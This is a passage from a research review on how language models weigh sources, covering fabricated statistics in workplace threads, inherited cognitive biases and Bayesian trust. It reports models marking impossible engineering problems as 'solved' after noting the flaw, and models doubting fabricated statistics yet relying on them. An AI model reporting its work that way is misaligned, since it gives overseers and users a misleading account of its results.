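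| Agent | No intervention | Price added | Told address is irrelevant to price | Told other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

Adding the price greatly changed the choices of the two smallest models but had very little effect on Qwen3.5, which still chose the preferred shop almost 94% of the time. Assumptions about price can therefore explain only a small part of its preference. It may have been making other assumptions, for example about quality or delivery, which adding the price would not rule out.

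Telling the agents that the address was irrelevant to the price had almost no effect, much like the instruction to ignore preconceptions about news outlets. Telling them that the other shop was cheap worked better, but only because it replaced one assumption with another. The developer would have to know which shop the agent tends to avoid, and the hint would mislead the agent whenever that shop was expensive.

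## Impossible statistics in a discussion among colleagues

Some of Song and colleagues' search agents relied on a shop's reputation because the price was missing. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested models that had enough information to tell when a source was wrong. The researchers put an analyst's estimate in a workplace discussion and sometimes backed it with impossible statistics. Models that could find the error when they reviewed the analyst's message alone often ignored it when they had to weigh the analyst against other sources.

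The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 32B and GPT-5.4.

### The message thread

The model acts as an assistant in a company's chat. In one case, an investment firm is discussing a business called Aurex and needs to know its retention, the percentage of customers who stay. A partner gives an estimate based on personal impression, and an analyst reports one from a statistical model. Another colleague passes on two more, one published by a bank and one from an executive at a company that uses Aurex. The partner then asks the assistant for its best estimate.

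The other two cases have the same structure. A marketing team wants to know the return on an advertising campaign, and a county health department wants to know how many residents have a disease.

Each source gives either a high or a low figure. For retention, the analyst says either 75% or 49%, while the others say either 80% to 85% or 45% to 48%. Pradhan and Goley tried every combination, so the number of other sources that agreed with the analyst ranged from none to all three. Their main comparisons use threads where none of the others agree with the analyst.

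### Six versions of the analyst's message

The analyst's estimate stays the same while its presentation changes:

- **Bare claim:** the analyst gives only the estimate.
- **Sound method, no statistics:** the analyst adds that the model used 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts.
- **Sound method, valid statistics:** the analyst also gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of 72% to 78%.
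- **Sound method, fabricated statistics:** the interval becomes 74.97% to 75.03%, with an extremely small p-value.
- **Unsuitable method, no statistics:** the analyst uses technical terms that don't fit the task.
- **Unsuitable method, with statistics:** the analyst adds a measure of how well the model fits the data.

Anyone who knows the standard formula can see that the narrow interval is impossible. With 2,400 accounts and 75% retention, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.88 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times narrower, which would require data on about 8 million accounts.

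The errors in the other two cases are harder to find. The marketing analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual division with all the others cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the analyst never mentions using that test, and a different test could give a lower p-value.

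In the health case, only a correlation changes, from 0.71 to 0.97. Pradhan and Goley argue that measurement error limits this correlation to about 0.75, but they cite published values up to about 0.87. The fabricated figure is therefore very implausible rather than strictly impossible.

### Measuring the analyst's influence

Pradhan and Goley calculate how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources towards the analyst:

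influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

Suppose the other sources give 85%, 82% and 80%, an average of about 82%, and the analyst gives 49%. If the model answers 54%, the analyst's influence is (54 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.85. An influence of 0 means the model matched the others' average, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure.

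When no colleague backed the analyst, a bare claim had little influence. Adding a sound method and valid statistics raised the score by an average of 0.45, with increases ranging from 0.24 for Qwen to 0.67 for OLMo. Adding an unsuitable method raised the score little more than a bare claim did, so technical language alone does not explain the increase.

Other cues had little effect. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest changed the score by only 0.02 on average. Making the partner sound senior had no overall effect, but the senior version only mentioned a meeting with other partners. That is a much weaker cue than the job titles in Mammen and colleagues' experiment.

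The way the analyst presented the estimate mattered less when other sources agreed with the estimate. But the influence score is also less sensitive then, so a lower score alone does not show that the presentation affected a model less. Following the other sources is not necessarily a mistake, because their separate estimates are better evidence than the invented majority percentages shown to model judges.

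### Finding the flaw alone and in the thread

Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to act as a statistical reviewer. Every model identified the impossibly narrow interval at least 95% of the time. In the thread, however, fabricated statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. If a sound method alone gave the analyst a score of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, fabricated ones would raise it to about 0.55.

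The 95% result covers only the retention case, while the 74% result combines all three cases. In the marketing case, the models found the flaw no more than 23% of the time even when they saw the message alone, so they could hardly have used it in the thread.

Pradhan and Goley ran a follow-up that can separate the cases. They asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The table shows, in percentages, how often each model found the flaw when it saw the message alone, and how often it chose the analyst in the thread when the statistics were valid and when they were fabricated.

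| Model | Retention: flaw found alone | Retention: analyst chosen | Health: flaw found alone | Health: analyst chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 98 → 52 | 96 | 98 → 100 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 98 → 72 | 97 | 98 → 98 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 92 → 76 | 84 | 88 → 93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95 | 49 → 39 | 93 | 88 → 89 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 97 | 98 → 99 | 75 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 → about 95 | 20 | 99 → 99 |

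In the retention case, some models clearly did use their knowledge. Opus chose the analyst in 94% of trials when the message had no statistics and 52% when it had the impossible interval. It also named the analyst as the least trustworthy source in 31% of trials with the impossible interval, but never with the valid one. For both Opus and Sonnet, the fabricated retention statistics gave the analyst no more influence over the estimate than the method alone did.

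The health case is better evidence that a model can fail to check a claim even when it is able to. Opus and Sonnet found the implausible correlation almost every time they reviewed it alone, but in the thread the correlation did not reduce their preference for the analyst. OLMo showed the same gap in the retention case.

The two tests differ in task as well as in the number of sources. A reviewer has to look for faults, while the assistant in the thread has to produce an estimate. All six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so Pradhan and Goley counted a flaw as found only when the model identified the specific error. Asking for an estimate from the analyst's message alone would show whether the other sources distract the model or it doesn't check statistics unless asked.

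It was reasonable to rely somewhat on the analyst even when the statistics were wrong. The other sources described their methods in much less detail or not at all, and an analyst who misreports an interval may still have the right estimate. Giving the analyst extra credit for the faulty statistics themselves is harder to defend.

### Doubting a figure and using it anyway

Pradhan and Goley could read the written reasoning of five models, and they used another model to search it for doubts about the fabricated statistics. The search found doubts in 12% to 29% of retention trials, depending on the model tested, but in no more than about 6% of marketing and health trials. These rates are approximate. In a check of 100 samples, a human reader found doubts in 24 and the searching model found them in 21, but only 13 samples were the same.

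Doubts often made little difference. When the models questioned the retention statistics, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time and Sonnet 48%. In one trial where the other sources put retention at about 82%, Sonnet called the analyst's interval suspicious, then gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated retention at 52% to 55%. In a health trial, Opus suggested that the high correlation might indicate overfitting, then cited the same correlation as a strength.

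*The SMeL Test* (2025) found that models could identify which sources were better, yet still relied on the worst ones, even when told to ignore them. This problem was smaller in reasoning models and sometimes absent. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, however, switching reasoning on did not help four models distinguish valid statistics from fabricated ones.

### Prompts to check the numbers

Pradhan and Goley tried adding three instructions to the prompt. The first, a general request to evaluate the sources critically, had little effect. The second told the model to check that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that were not. The third was a checklist of specific errors, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size, and told the model to give less weight to any source that failed. Pradhan and Goley consider the checklist unrealistic because whoever writes it has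 to know what kind of error to expect.

The table shows the analyst's influence with fabricated statistics, followed by the figure with valid ones.

| Model | No instruction | Verify consistency | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
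| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result "blanket skepticism" because the instructions that reduced trust in fabricated statistics usually reduced trust in valid ones too. The checklist cut Sonnet's reliance on the analyst by 0.45 when the statistics were fabricated, but also by 0.30 when they were valid.

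The checklist widened the gap in reliance between valid and fabricated statistics in all six models, so that description is too harsh on it. For Opus, the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, since its reliance on fabricated statistics fell by 0.22 and its reliance on valid ones by only 0.04. Qwen and OLMo relied more on the analyst in both conditions, which isn't scepticism. The description fits the instruction to verify consistency better, because that instruction substantially widened the gap only for Opus.

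The threads have no correct answer, so these scores cannot show whether an instruction made the estimates more accurate. An influence of 0.50 for an analyst with valid statistics may be better or worse than 0.68.

### Inside two of the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of checking in the activations of Qwen and OLMo. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations from one case and tested them on another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes distinguished suitable from unsuitable methods with scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. For valid and fabricated statistics, the scores were only 0.52 and 0.56, compared with about 0.87 in both models when the analyst's message appeared alone. The 0.87 figure is generous, because a probe that got every answer the wrong way round would also score 1. Neither model therefore seems to have a general signal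 for faulty statistics when it reads the thread. But OLMo's activations did contain a signal for the specific error in the retention case, where a probe trained and tested on that case scored 0.995. In a separate test, Pradhan and Goley disrupted the activations for the analyst's description and then restored them piece by piece. The description strongly affected the estimate when the analyst stood alone but had little effect when most sources agreed.

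### Why a usable number may escape checking

Pradhan and Goley suggest that training gives models little reason to check statistics. Published figures are nearly always consistent with the methods described beside them, so a good description usually indicates good figures. Training on reasoning tasks also tends to reward working from the numbers given rather than questioning them.

A model may also be less likely to check a number it can use. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported statements to maths problems and gave them to four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters. One problem left out the price needed to solve it. When the added statement gave the seller's birthplace, a model replied that it had no financial information. When the statement gave a price of $3, the model used it to calculate an answer of $42. Across the models, usable statements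 reduced the share of replies that pointed out the missing information by 8 to 30 percentage points.

Madiraju acknowledges that it is often reasonable to accept a price the user supplies, and the main test did not tell the models to rely only on the original problem. The assistant can use the analyst's estimate in the same way, since it provides a precise number when the assistant has to give one.

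### Newer models and impossible problems

The best models of late 2026 can reject impossible information without being warned about it, at least when no other sources are present. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and an impossible one, such as a beam whose gauge reading contradicted the other data. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems.

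Three other recent Claude models failed 12 of 90 attempts between them. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still marked the original as "solved". Software that read only the status would miss the correction, which an engineer would see by reading the whole reply.

Yang and Wang then tested four Claude models with a different answer format that let them mark a problem as "flawed" and explain why. Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from nine, but solved only 19 of the valid ones, down from 24. This resembles the trade-off in the message threads. The net effect was still clearly positive, as Opus 4.8 handled both versions correctly in 19 pairs, up from eight.

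## Whether AI systems inherit human biases

The evidence that models picked up authority bias and the bandwagon effect from human writing is weaker than these names suggest, because people often conflate three different claims. Both terms come from research on people, which makes a human origin natural to assume. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists training text and human feedback among the root causes of such biases.

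The most modest claim is that a model shows an effect that meets the definition of a human bias. To support this claim, researchers only need to show that the model's answer shifts in the expected direction when the cue changes.

A stronger claim is that the effect follows the same pattern in models as in people, including disappearing under the same conditions. Testing it requires comparing models and people, preferably on the same material.

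An AI system has inherited a bias if the bias came from human text or human feedback. Similar behaviour in people and models can't establish this, because they might develop the same bias separately. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that this happens with anchoring, where a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. It attributes anchoring to processing information in sequence, which both people and models do. To show that a bias is inherited, researchers need to change the training data and see whether the bias changes, or at least trace the bias to something measurable in the data.

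### Intuitive errors that appeared and disappeared

An early study made it seem plausible that AI systems inherit human biases. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The tempting answer for the rice cooker's price is $160, but it is actually $80. They also asked 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where a whale's gills are.

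The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Larger models more often gave the tempting wrong answer, and a late version of GPT-3 did so on 86.7% of the puzzles. These errors largely disappeared in ChatGPT, which answered 79.5% of all 200 questions correctly, and GPT-4, which answered 97% correctly. Both models were also trained on human writing, so such training does not make these errors inevitable.

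GPT-3's errors depended on the same wording that misleads people. Given a puzzle about 2 cleaners who take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, it tended to continue the pattern and answer that 5 cleaners need 5 hours for 5 rooms. When Hagendorff and Fabi changed one number to break such patterns, it answered 86% of the altered puzzles correctly. This suggests that GPT-3 was completing a familiar pattern of words and numbers, which can produce mistakes that look human without anything like human intuition.

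Later studies tested many more biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* covers 30 biases in 20 models, with 30,000 tests based on management decisions. In the anchoring test, a manager chooses what percentage of a budget to allocate. In one version, the manager is first asked whether they intend to allocate more than a given figure, such as 87%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the effect is in the same direction as in humans.

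Most of the average scores were positive, but two were strongly negative. People tend to prefer keeping things as they are, and to hold on to losing investments while selling winning ones, but the models tended to do the opposite in both cases. The score for the bandwagon effect averaged 0.33 but ranged from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so models that all learned from human writing can differ widely in how strongly they show the same bias. No people took these tests, so the results support only the most modest claim about whether AI systems inherit human biases.

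In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models to test for eight biases. The models behaved as the bias would predict in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Other studies found that models' errors differ from people's. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites one study in which models' biases on mathematical questions were unlike people's, and another in which models did not make the same errors as children. A third found that popular models generally failed to reproduce the way question wording biases people's survey answers, especially after training on human feedback. This suggests that such feedback does not always make models' biases more like people's.

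### Biases in newer models

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors earlier models made on classic psychological tests. But these tests are famous, so the models may have learned the answers.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 less familiar scenarios from the set of 30,000, five for each of six biases. Irrelevant details still moved the average answers of the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models by roughly a quarter of the answer scale.

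Kraishan also tested whether reasoning reduces models' biases. Models were slightly more biased with reasoning than without it, though the difference was not significant. Psychologists often attribute biases in people to quick, intuitive judgements, which slower thinking can correct. If models' biases worked the same way, reasoning should have reduced them. Telling a model to restate every number in the question reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but five are too few to be confident in the result.

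Kraishan's most surprising result, which needs checking, is that only anchoring ran in the human direction, while four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in all seven models. These four included framing (responding to how the same facts are presented) and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), both of which had run in the human direction in the original 20 models.

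The reversal may come from the scoring. The original formula subtracts the answer given with the biasing detail from the answer given without it, then multiplies the result by 1 or −1, depending on the scenario. Kraishan's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order but uses the same multiplier. Unless the software corrects for this, most of the signs will be reversed. The original formula can also measure answers against a reference point, which might be why the anchoring result was different. The comparison of reasoning models uses the size of each effect, so a wrong sign would not change it.

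### Repeated statements in people and GPT-3

The illusory truth effect allows a better comparison between people and models because researchers have given both the same statements. In the first experiment, in 1977, students rated plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. They rated repeated statements, whether true or false, as more likely to be true than new ones. Across later studies, repetition raised truth ratings by about half a standard deviation, according to *CogBias* (2026).

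The usual explanation is fluency. A familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The effect is weaker after a longer delay and disappears if people judge the statement's truth when they first see it.

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 people in the UK with 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and then a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. They rated each statement from 1 to 6 for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful it was).

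Rating statements for interest, importance and cheerfulness as well as truth helps to show whether repetition affects judgements of truth in particular, which it does if only the truth rating rises. People often like things more just because they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If repetition raises all the ratings, general familiarity could explain the whole change.

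Griffin and colleagues described the change with this equation:

new rating = old rating + offset + tilt × (old rating − 3.5)

The old rating is a statement's average rating when participants had not seen it before. The offset is the change in rating for a statement that starts in the middle of the scale, and a negative tilt means that repetition raises the rating less when the old rating is higher. For people's truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 and the tilt was −0.15. A statement rated 2.5 when new, one point below the middle of the scale, would therefore rise to 2.5 + 0.26 + 0.15 = 2.91.

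The table shows the offsets when participants had first rated the statement on a different scale. Only those for truth were statistically significant.

| Rating | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 |

This is good evidence of a similar pattern in GPT-3 and people. GPT-3's effect may not be twice as large, because the margins of error overlap. Repetition also did not raise truth ratings for either GPT-3 or people if they had rated the statement's truth the first time they saw it.

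However, that shared limit may have different causes in GPT-3 and in people. GPT-3 had no memory of the first round, so Griffin and colleagues listed its earlier ratings in the second prompt. The model could copy its earlier truth rating from the prompt, while people had to remember theirs.

### Four models with four different patterns

A newer experiment suggests that GPT-3's results do not apply to models in general. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) reused the 100 statements in a simulated social media feed and collected 336,000 ratings from four small models. Each model played a user who scrolled through five sets of four posts. One statement appeared in every set, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

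The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones, in points on this scale.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth rating rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, since its importance rating rose most. GPT-5-nano's truth rating did not change significantly, and Llama's rose slightly while its other ratings fell.

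The case for Gemma is weaker than this suggests. All of its ratings rose, but the people Griffin and colleagues tested raised only their truth ratings. When Bouleimen and colleagues fitted an equation like the one above, Gemma's offsets for truth and importance were nearly the same, at 0.87 and 0.88.

By that measure, Llama comes closest to people. Its truth offset was 0.26 and its tilt was −0.15, the same as people's to two decimal places, and repetition did not significantly change its offsets for importance or interest. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the scales and the number of repetitions differed. Llama's sentiment ratings also fell, while people's did not. Still, whether Gemma is the most human of the four depends on the analysis.

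Repetition also explained little of the variation in ratings. Together with the model and the type of rating, it accounted for only 6.4%, while the statement itself accounted for about 24% and the surrounding posts for 25%. Running the same simulation again gave almost identical ratings, so the 336,000 ratings contain much less information than that many independent ratings would.

These results help to interpret the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which models favoured a fact when its table appeared twice. That experiment measured only which fact the model chose, so it could not distinguish stronger belief in the repeated fact from a general response to familiar text.

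### Swapping the data used for fine-tuning

All of these experiments repeat a statement in the prompt, so they can't show where the effect comes from. The two main stages of a model's training are pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and fine-tuning, which adapts it, often with examples of instructions and good answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested which stage matters more by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models.

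The researchers used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction set and on the other model's, and repeated each combination with three random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases and treated each model's scores as a profile.

Models had more similar bias profiles when they shared their pretraining than when they shared their fine-tuning instructions, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group are closer to each other than to the other group. Grouping models by pretraining scored 0.10, by instructions 0.03 and at random 0.01.

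Pretraining therefore mattered more, but even 0.10 means that the two groups overlapped heavily. Changing the random seed could also move an individual bias from near zero to much higher. Averaging over the seeds gave a more stable profile.

In one test of whether models judge believable conclusions to be more logical, T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero before fine-tuning, showing almost no bias. After fine-tuning on their usual instructions, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most versions kept the same direction of bias. Pretraining seems to have shaped how the models responded to fine-tuning, though the original models may also have followed the questions too poorly for a bias to show.

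This evidence does not establish that the biases came from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are closer in size, but neither comparison changed only the pretraining text. The main experiment also used example answers rather than human ratings of the model's answers, so it provides little evidence about the effect of human feedback.

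Fine-tuning can change how models treat sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that two models built from the same Llama 3.1 base differed greatly in how strongly they preferred some US news outlets to others.

### How often a name appears in training

Another approach is to search the training text itself. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They then asked the models which of two names was more popular.

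The larger model's ranking closely followed the number of mentions in the training text, with an average correlation of 0.80. But the researchers had chosen the 200 most and 200 least mentioned names of each type from a larger sample, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation was 0.51 among only the most mentioned names and 0.31 among only the least mentioned. For the least mentioned names, visits to their Wikipedia pages had a correlation of 0.10 with mentions, so the model's ranking followed the training text more closely than this measure of public interest did.

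The study plausibly links a model's judgement to its training text, though a correlation can't prove the cause. The models were asked about popularity, and the number of mentions is a sensible clue to that, so the result isn't evidence of an error. The link would become a bias if familiarity also made an answer seem more correct.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested how the popularity of answer options affects 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters and several more powerful ones. The study kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied how famous the wrong options were, measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models on one set of questions.

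| Model | Random wrong options | All more famous than the right answer | All less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of −0.89 between choosing a famous option and being right. That figure comes from the version of the test in which every wrong option is more famous than the right answer. A model that guessed at random would also pick a more famous name whenever it was wrong, so the test's design produces much of the correlation.

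Changes in accuracy are a fairer measure, but they are less consistent. Famous wrong options reduced the accuracy of Claude and Gemini by 6 to 7 points but did not meaningfully reduce that of the four smaller models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name can be easier to rule out when it has little to do with the question. This may explain the smaller models' results, but Claude and Gemini, the stronger models, should have been at least as good at ruling out such names. The smaller models did lose 3 to 6 points in another version that combined one very famous wrong option with two moderately famous ones.

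A preference for familiar names could partly explain why models favour well-known publications and shops. It can't be the whole explanation, because most of Song and colleagues' search agents favoured Walmart but not Target, though both are very well known.

### Amplified human biases or artefacts

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, make the strongest case that AI systems inherit human biases. They argue that models acquire the biases of the people who wrote their training text, often exaggerated, and that training on human preferences hides some of these biases without removing them. As an example, they cite models that describe African Americans positively when asked directly but judge people who write in African American English more harshly.

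Much of the evidence from Marin-Llobet and colleagues concerns social prejudice, where a link to human text is easier to see. Earlier research found the same associations in large text collections. There is no equally direct evidence for badges or like counts. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also describe biases that probably did not come from training text, such as a preference for text written by language models and new prejudices about invented groups. These examples show that a model can develop a bias without inheriting it, and they support the researchers' warning that cleaner data won't solve the problem.

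Many of these effects may instead be artefacts of wording or unstable behaviour. GPT-3's intuitive errors mostly disappeared when the misleading pattern was removed from a puzzle. Some bias scores depended on the random seed, and the surrounding posts affected ratings far more than repetition did. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* describes an earlier study in which many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers came from arithmetic mistakes or reasoning that did not match the answer, rather than from a recognisable human bias.

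An unstable effect can still be real. People's biases also depend on wording, and averaging over many prompts can reveal a consistent tendency that a single prompt would miss. But instability makes it less informative to name a model's effect after a human bias, because knowing that people show the bias tells us little about how a particular model will behave.

### Recognising what might bias a reader

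A model that has learned about human biases might recognise text that exploits them. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested this on six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, using 50 news articles. Two trained annotators marked passages likely to trigger any of nine biases, including authority bias, the bandwagon effect and the illusory truth effect, and a third person settled the final labels.

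The models had to name the biases in each article and point to the passages responsible. Fettach and De Bie scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds everything the annotators marked and nothing else. With ten example articles in the prompt, the models scored 0.64 to 0.69 for naming the biases, compared with 0.75 when the researchers scored one annotator against the other. For locating the passages, the best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for one annotator against the other.

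The first result is less impressive for the illusory truth effect. The models averaged 0.89 for detecting it, but the annotators found it in 45 of the 50 articles, so a program that reported it in every article would have scored 0.95.

The models found authority bias in too many articles, an average of 30 compared with the annotators' 19. Just over half of the passages they marked came from articles in which the annotators had found no authority bias. In one article, all six models marked a sentence that only attributed a fact to a public health agency, although the annotators' rules required that a person's or organisation's credentials take the place of evidence. Text that only the models marked contained terms such as "expert" or "study" 59% of the time, compared with 26% for random passages of the same length. The models seem to have responded largely to these words.

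Better instructions might help, because the models received one-line definitions while the annotators had a detailed guide and two rounds of practice. The labels record which passages the annotators thought would bias a reader, but nobody measured whether the articles changed readers' beliefs.

A model may recognise a trigger and still be influenced by it. Pradhan and Goley's models sometimes doubted an analyst's statistics but relied on the analyst anyway. BAIT did not test whether the quoted experts affected the models' own judgements.

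## Telling bias from reasonable trust in a source

A cue has biased a model only if it moves the model's judgement by more or less than its value as evidence warrants. Bayes' rule gives the right size for the change:

odds after seeing the source = odds from the content × likelihood ratio of the source

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how often the source appears with true claims divided by how often it appears with false ones. A ratio of 1 means the source gives no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

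Suppose, as before, that a model puts the probability that the water is unsafe at 60% without the water agency's name and 90% with it. The odds rise from 1.5 to 9, so the model has given the name a likelihood ratio of 6. That is correct if the agency is six times as likely to issue this warning when the water is unsafe as when it is safe. An agency that tests the water regularly may well have a higher ratio, and then the model has given its name too little weight.

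### The rule applied to the health videos

The Chinese health videos that Huang and colleagues collected allow a rough calculation for real accounts. Their scores imply that organisation accounts posted 18 of the 100 true videos and 6 of the 100 false ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the content alone makes a claim 20% likely, the organisation's name should raise its odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. Unverified accounts posted 27 of the true videos and 64 of the false ones, so an unverified account's name should lower the same claim's probability to about 10%.

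The researchers built the sample from debunked rumours and officially confirmed claims, so it does not show the platforms' real rates. With only six false videos, the 95% interval for the ratio of 3 is about 1.2 to 7, which would put the claim's probability between 24% and 64%.

The content may also provide some of the same evidence as the name. If official accounts word their claims more carefully, and a model has already given a claim credit for that, tripling the odds because of the name counts the same evidence twice. Strictly, the ratio should compare true and false claims whose content is equally convincing.

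Organisation names shifted the models' scores in the direction these counts support. The published scores can't show whether the shift was too large, because a rating from 1 to 7 is not a probability. Even the lower scores on false videos could reflect reasonable trust. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer.

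Changes in percentage points can also mislead. Moving from 50% to 55% takes little evidence, while moving from 95% to 99% takes much more (*Pander Score*, 2026). The first multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and the second by about 5.2, although the second is the smaller change in points. *Pander Score*, a measure of how far models defer to users, therefore uses the logarithm of the odds.

### How closely models follow the rule

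Errors are easiest to identify when researchers know how reliable the source is. When Guo and colleagues told two small models how often a source was right, the models trusted bad sources too much and responded too little to the difference between bad and good ones.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that models followed Bayesian principles well when the evidence was true, but did not do so consistently with other kinds of evidence.

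Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with real news sites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, told them that a named site had given a particular figure, and asked again. The size of the change in a model's answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

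The models had information about the sites' reliability that they did not fully use in their answers. When asked to rate each site's reliability before answering again, they gave ratings that correlated with published ones at 0.41. The test may understate how well models can use a source, because four of the five figures offered for each question were wrong by a factor of two or three, whichever site the prompt named. A model that could already answer correctly had no reason to change its answer for any site.

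Ashkinaze and colleagues also expect a model to keep a correct answer whenever it is shown a wrong one, and 299 American users agreed with this standard. It conflicts with the one Shapira and colleagues propose. A model that is only 60% sure of its answer should often defer to a reliable source, even though the source will sometimes be wrong.

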